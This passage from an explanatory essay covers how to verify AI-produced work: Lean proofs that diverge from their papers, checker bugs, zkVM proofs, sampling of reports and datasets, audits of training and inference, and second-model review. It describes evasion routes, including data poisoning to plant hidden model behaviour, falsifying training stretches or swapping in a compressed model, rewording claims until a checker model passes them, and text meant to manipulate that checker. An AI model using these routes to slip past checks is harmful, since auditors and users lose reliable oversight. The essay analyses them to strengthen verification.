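A Lean file can also be accurate but prove less than the paper. Of the 290 theorems in the October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI hadn't said otherwise. The issue came up again on December 5, when the company posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must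 be the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers say there are infinitely many.

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a statement with the paper quickly, but some statements depend on long definitions. The company Axiom has formalized the 15,000-page classification of the finite simple groups. The file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of Lean, and around 5,600 of them, about 2%, contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. That agrees with an estimate quoted in *Why Lean?* (2026) that between 95% and 99% of formal proofs need no human review. Reading 5,600 lines of definitions carefully is still a lot of work, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have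 checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no error in the definitions has made the statement false, but only weak evidence that none has made it easier to prove.

Checking a random sample of those definitions isn't enough, because a mistake in one can change the theorem. But the producer can make the full reading easier. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues published an audit document for their AI-written formalization of a cryptographic protocol, because only people can confirm that the Lean statements match the paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a prototype that sets each English theorem beside its Lean version, which made the review significantly easier. Formalizing the 30 pages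 of mathematics also exposed an error in them, since one protocol hid the producer's data slightly less perfectly than the company had claimed.

Mismatches occur even when a producer has no reason to deceive. The owner of a hobby site applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

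### What Lean leaves open about the written proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and found that the two differ. One lemma bounds the derivatives of a function using those of another. The written version needs four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five because its argument is different. The Lean bound is weaker, so it doesn't establish the lemma as written.

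In their simplest example, someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but factorises it wrongly as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked a chatbot to turn this argument into Lean. It found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Lean accepted that proof even though the original argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct, but deny that it verifies the written paper. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result limits methods that must work for every possible text, and a reader with one statement to compare doesn't need such a method. How much the divergence matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know that solutions can blow up can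 ignore the lemma, but someone who plans to use the lemma with four derivatives in another paper can't rely on Lean for it.

Others doubt that a machine check can ever be enough. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that large numbers of unread proofs use up the limited attention this takes. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees that acceptance is social but points out that a machine eventually certified Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which referees couldn't certify and which had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and says he won't *know*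 they are true until he has studied them.

DeMillo and Lipton also object that something has to check the checker. AI models gave that worry some substance in 2026, when they found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he hasn't seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but Lean's developers responded anyway. There are now 36 independent checkers, and one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. An undetected kernel error now seems a much smaller risk than a misread definition.

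### Software

A zkVM proof covers only one run of a program. It can show that a program was compiled correctly or that it passed every test in a given file, but not how it behaves on inputs that aren't in the file.

Suppose an AI model writes a 100,000-line login system, and one line lets in anyone who types a particular 64-bit code. A million random tests would include that code with a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion, so the system would almost certainly pass, and a proof that it passed would be valid. The program behaves wrongly on only one input in 18 billion billion, but an attacker who knows the code can use that input to log in.

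A proof about *all* inputs would rule this out, and Lean can check such proofs too. Writing them used to take a lot of work. Langley cites the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. AI models now do much of this work. Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner, a computer scientist who works on Lean.

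The guarantee still covers only the stated property, which for con-leche is that whatever it accepts is consistent with ordinary set theory. A checker that rejected everything would also have this property, so the evidence that con-leche is useful comes from its run through Mathlib, not from the theorem. The guarantee also depends on the compiler having turned con-leche into machine code correctly. To guard against a compiler bug, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and had the translation proved faithful. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a way to avoid trusting the compiler, by proving properties of the machine code.

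An error in the program that defines the property can do as much damage as one in the program under test. In March 2026 Google used a succinct proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, without revealing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that the security firm Trail of Bits then found bugs in the code meant to evaluate the algorithm, and used them to produce a valid proof that it had an even better algorithm, although it didn't.

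### Reports and datasets

Sampling suits claims that a reader can judge one at a time, such as dates, quotations, citations and the labels in a dataset. The producer can speed up each check by attaching the passage that supports the claim. If this cut an expert's time per claim from 17 minutes to three, a sample of 299 claims would take about 15 hours instead of 85. The expert would still have to open the source, because a genuine passage can mean something else in context.

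Checking claims one at a time misses other faults. Even if every sentence about a single trial is true, a review of medical trials might count one trial twice because two papers reported it, use a different set of patients in each table, or draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. Programs can find some of these faults by checking the whole artifact. Hashing a million records to find exact duplicates takes seconds, so there is no reason to sample. Nobody has a formal test for an overstated conclusion, but the conclusion is short, and an expert can read it along with the claims it directly depends on.

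A sample can reveal some faults that no single record shows. If 15% of the patients in a dataset should be over 70 and none are, 299 random records will make this obvious, because the missing patients belong to a large group whose expected share is known. If a report leaves out three unfavourable studies, a sample of the report won't show the omission in this way.

Small errors in a dataset are often harmless. Randomly mislabelling 1% of a million images usually does little harm to a model trained on them. But if someone plants 250 records among the million to teach the model a hidden behaviour, a random sample of 299 has only a 7% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 12,000, and the expert still has to recognise the planted record as suspicious.

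### Records of training and inference

Suppose a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset. It can support this claim by saving the model's weights at regular intervals and committing to the saved states, the order of the data and the random seeds. The checker then picks some of these intervals at random. For each one, it loads the saved state at the start, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved state.

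With 10,000 stretches, repeating 29 of them takes 0.3% of the original computing. If the company falsified at least 10% of the stretches, the checker finds a false one 95% of the time. But each stretch of training starts from the state in which the previous one ended. If the company trained the model on something undeclared in just one stretch, every later state changes, yet the later stretches still match when repeated. The checker has to repeat the altered stretch itself to catch it, and 29 repeats include that stretch only 0.3% of the time.

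If a second company repeats the whole training and gets a different final model, the checker can find even one false stretch. It asks both companies for the model's state halfway through training. If the states match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The checker keeps halving the disputed part in this way, and after about 14 comparisons a single stretch is left, which it reruns to see who is wrong. This requires somebody to pay for the second training run and at least one of the two companies to be honest.

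It also requires that honest runs agree exactly, and on today's hardware they often don't. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, numbers between 256 and 512 are spaced two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. Graphics cards split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the type of card, the software and how many other requests the card is handling. In training, each step starts from the rounded results of the last, so small differences build up.

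One remedy is to fix the order of every operation. Honest runs then match bit for bit, so the parties can compare short hashes, but the computation may be slower and all parties need compatible hardware and software. The alternative is to accept small differences. Starting each repeat from a saved state helps keep them small, because rounding errors can build up over only one stretch. But changing a single bit changes the hash completely, so the checker has to receive and compare the actual weights. A dishonest company could also push the weights slightly in the same direction during every stretch, staying within the permitted margin each time.

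Inference is easier to re-run because each answer can be checked separately. The company commits to a log of questions, answers and random seeds, and the checker, or someone trusted with the weights, runs the promised model on a random selection. Whoever runs the model can give it the whole recorded answer at once and see which token it would have chosen at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again, and an early mismatch doesn't affect the comparison at later positions.

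A checker can allow for rounding by tolerating a limited number of mismatches. Suppose answers from the promised model match the re-run on 98% of tokens, while answers from a cheaper model match on 90%. A 500-token answer then has about 10 mismatches if it came from the promised model and about 50 if it came from the cheaper one. If mismatches occur independently, a limit of 25 mismatches wrongly flags fewer than one in 50,000 answers from the promised model and misses fewer than one in 5,000 from the cheaper one. If the company used the cheaper model for 1% of its answers, re-running 300 answers would probably catch it.

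A lightly compressed copy of the right model is harder to detect. If its answers match the right model's 97% of the time, the checker needs about 2,600 tokens to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If the company uses the copy only occasionally, the copy's answers are hard to detect among the right model's. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs of inference, which would remove the need to re-run the model but require much more computation from the producer.

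### Having a second model read everything

The simplest way to check many artifacts is to give the whole artifact to another AI model. This requires no special format or help from the producer. The second model can look for contradictions, omissions and weak conclusions as well as false claims. Machine time grows in proportion to the artifact's length, but it is usually affordable at the $1.16 per claim in Huang and colleagues' study.

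Models are already good at finding real faults, and in two cases the finding was easy to confirm. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Lean code matched the lemma they were worried about, it found the difference between four and five derivatives in less than three and a half minutes and gave line numbers. An AI auditor also found the flaw in OpenVM's library, and Chaliasos and Pham write that a person could see from a very quick look that the report was worth passing on.

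A report that the model found nothing is much harder to confirm. The checker then has to trust that the model is competent and honest, and the model's accuracy on typical artifacts is a poor guide to its accuracy in the worst case. A producer with access to the same model can privately reword a false claim until the model accepts it, just as it can retry a succinct argument. The artifact might also contain text written to manipulate the model.

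Experts can measure some of this by spot-checking the claims the second model has passed. If 500 of a report's 10,000 claims are false and the model catches 400 of them, about 1% of the claims it passes are false. An expert who checks 299 of the passed claims at random then has a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. At the same error rate, a longer report wouldn't require more expert checks, though the model would still have to read all of it.

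Adding a third model might reduce the 100 remaining errors to 20 if it also catches 80% of false claims and its mistakes are independent of the second model's. If the two models were trained on much the same data and make the same mistakes, the third could leave all 100.
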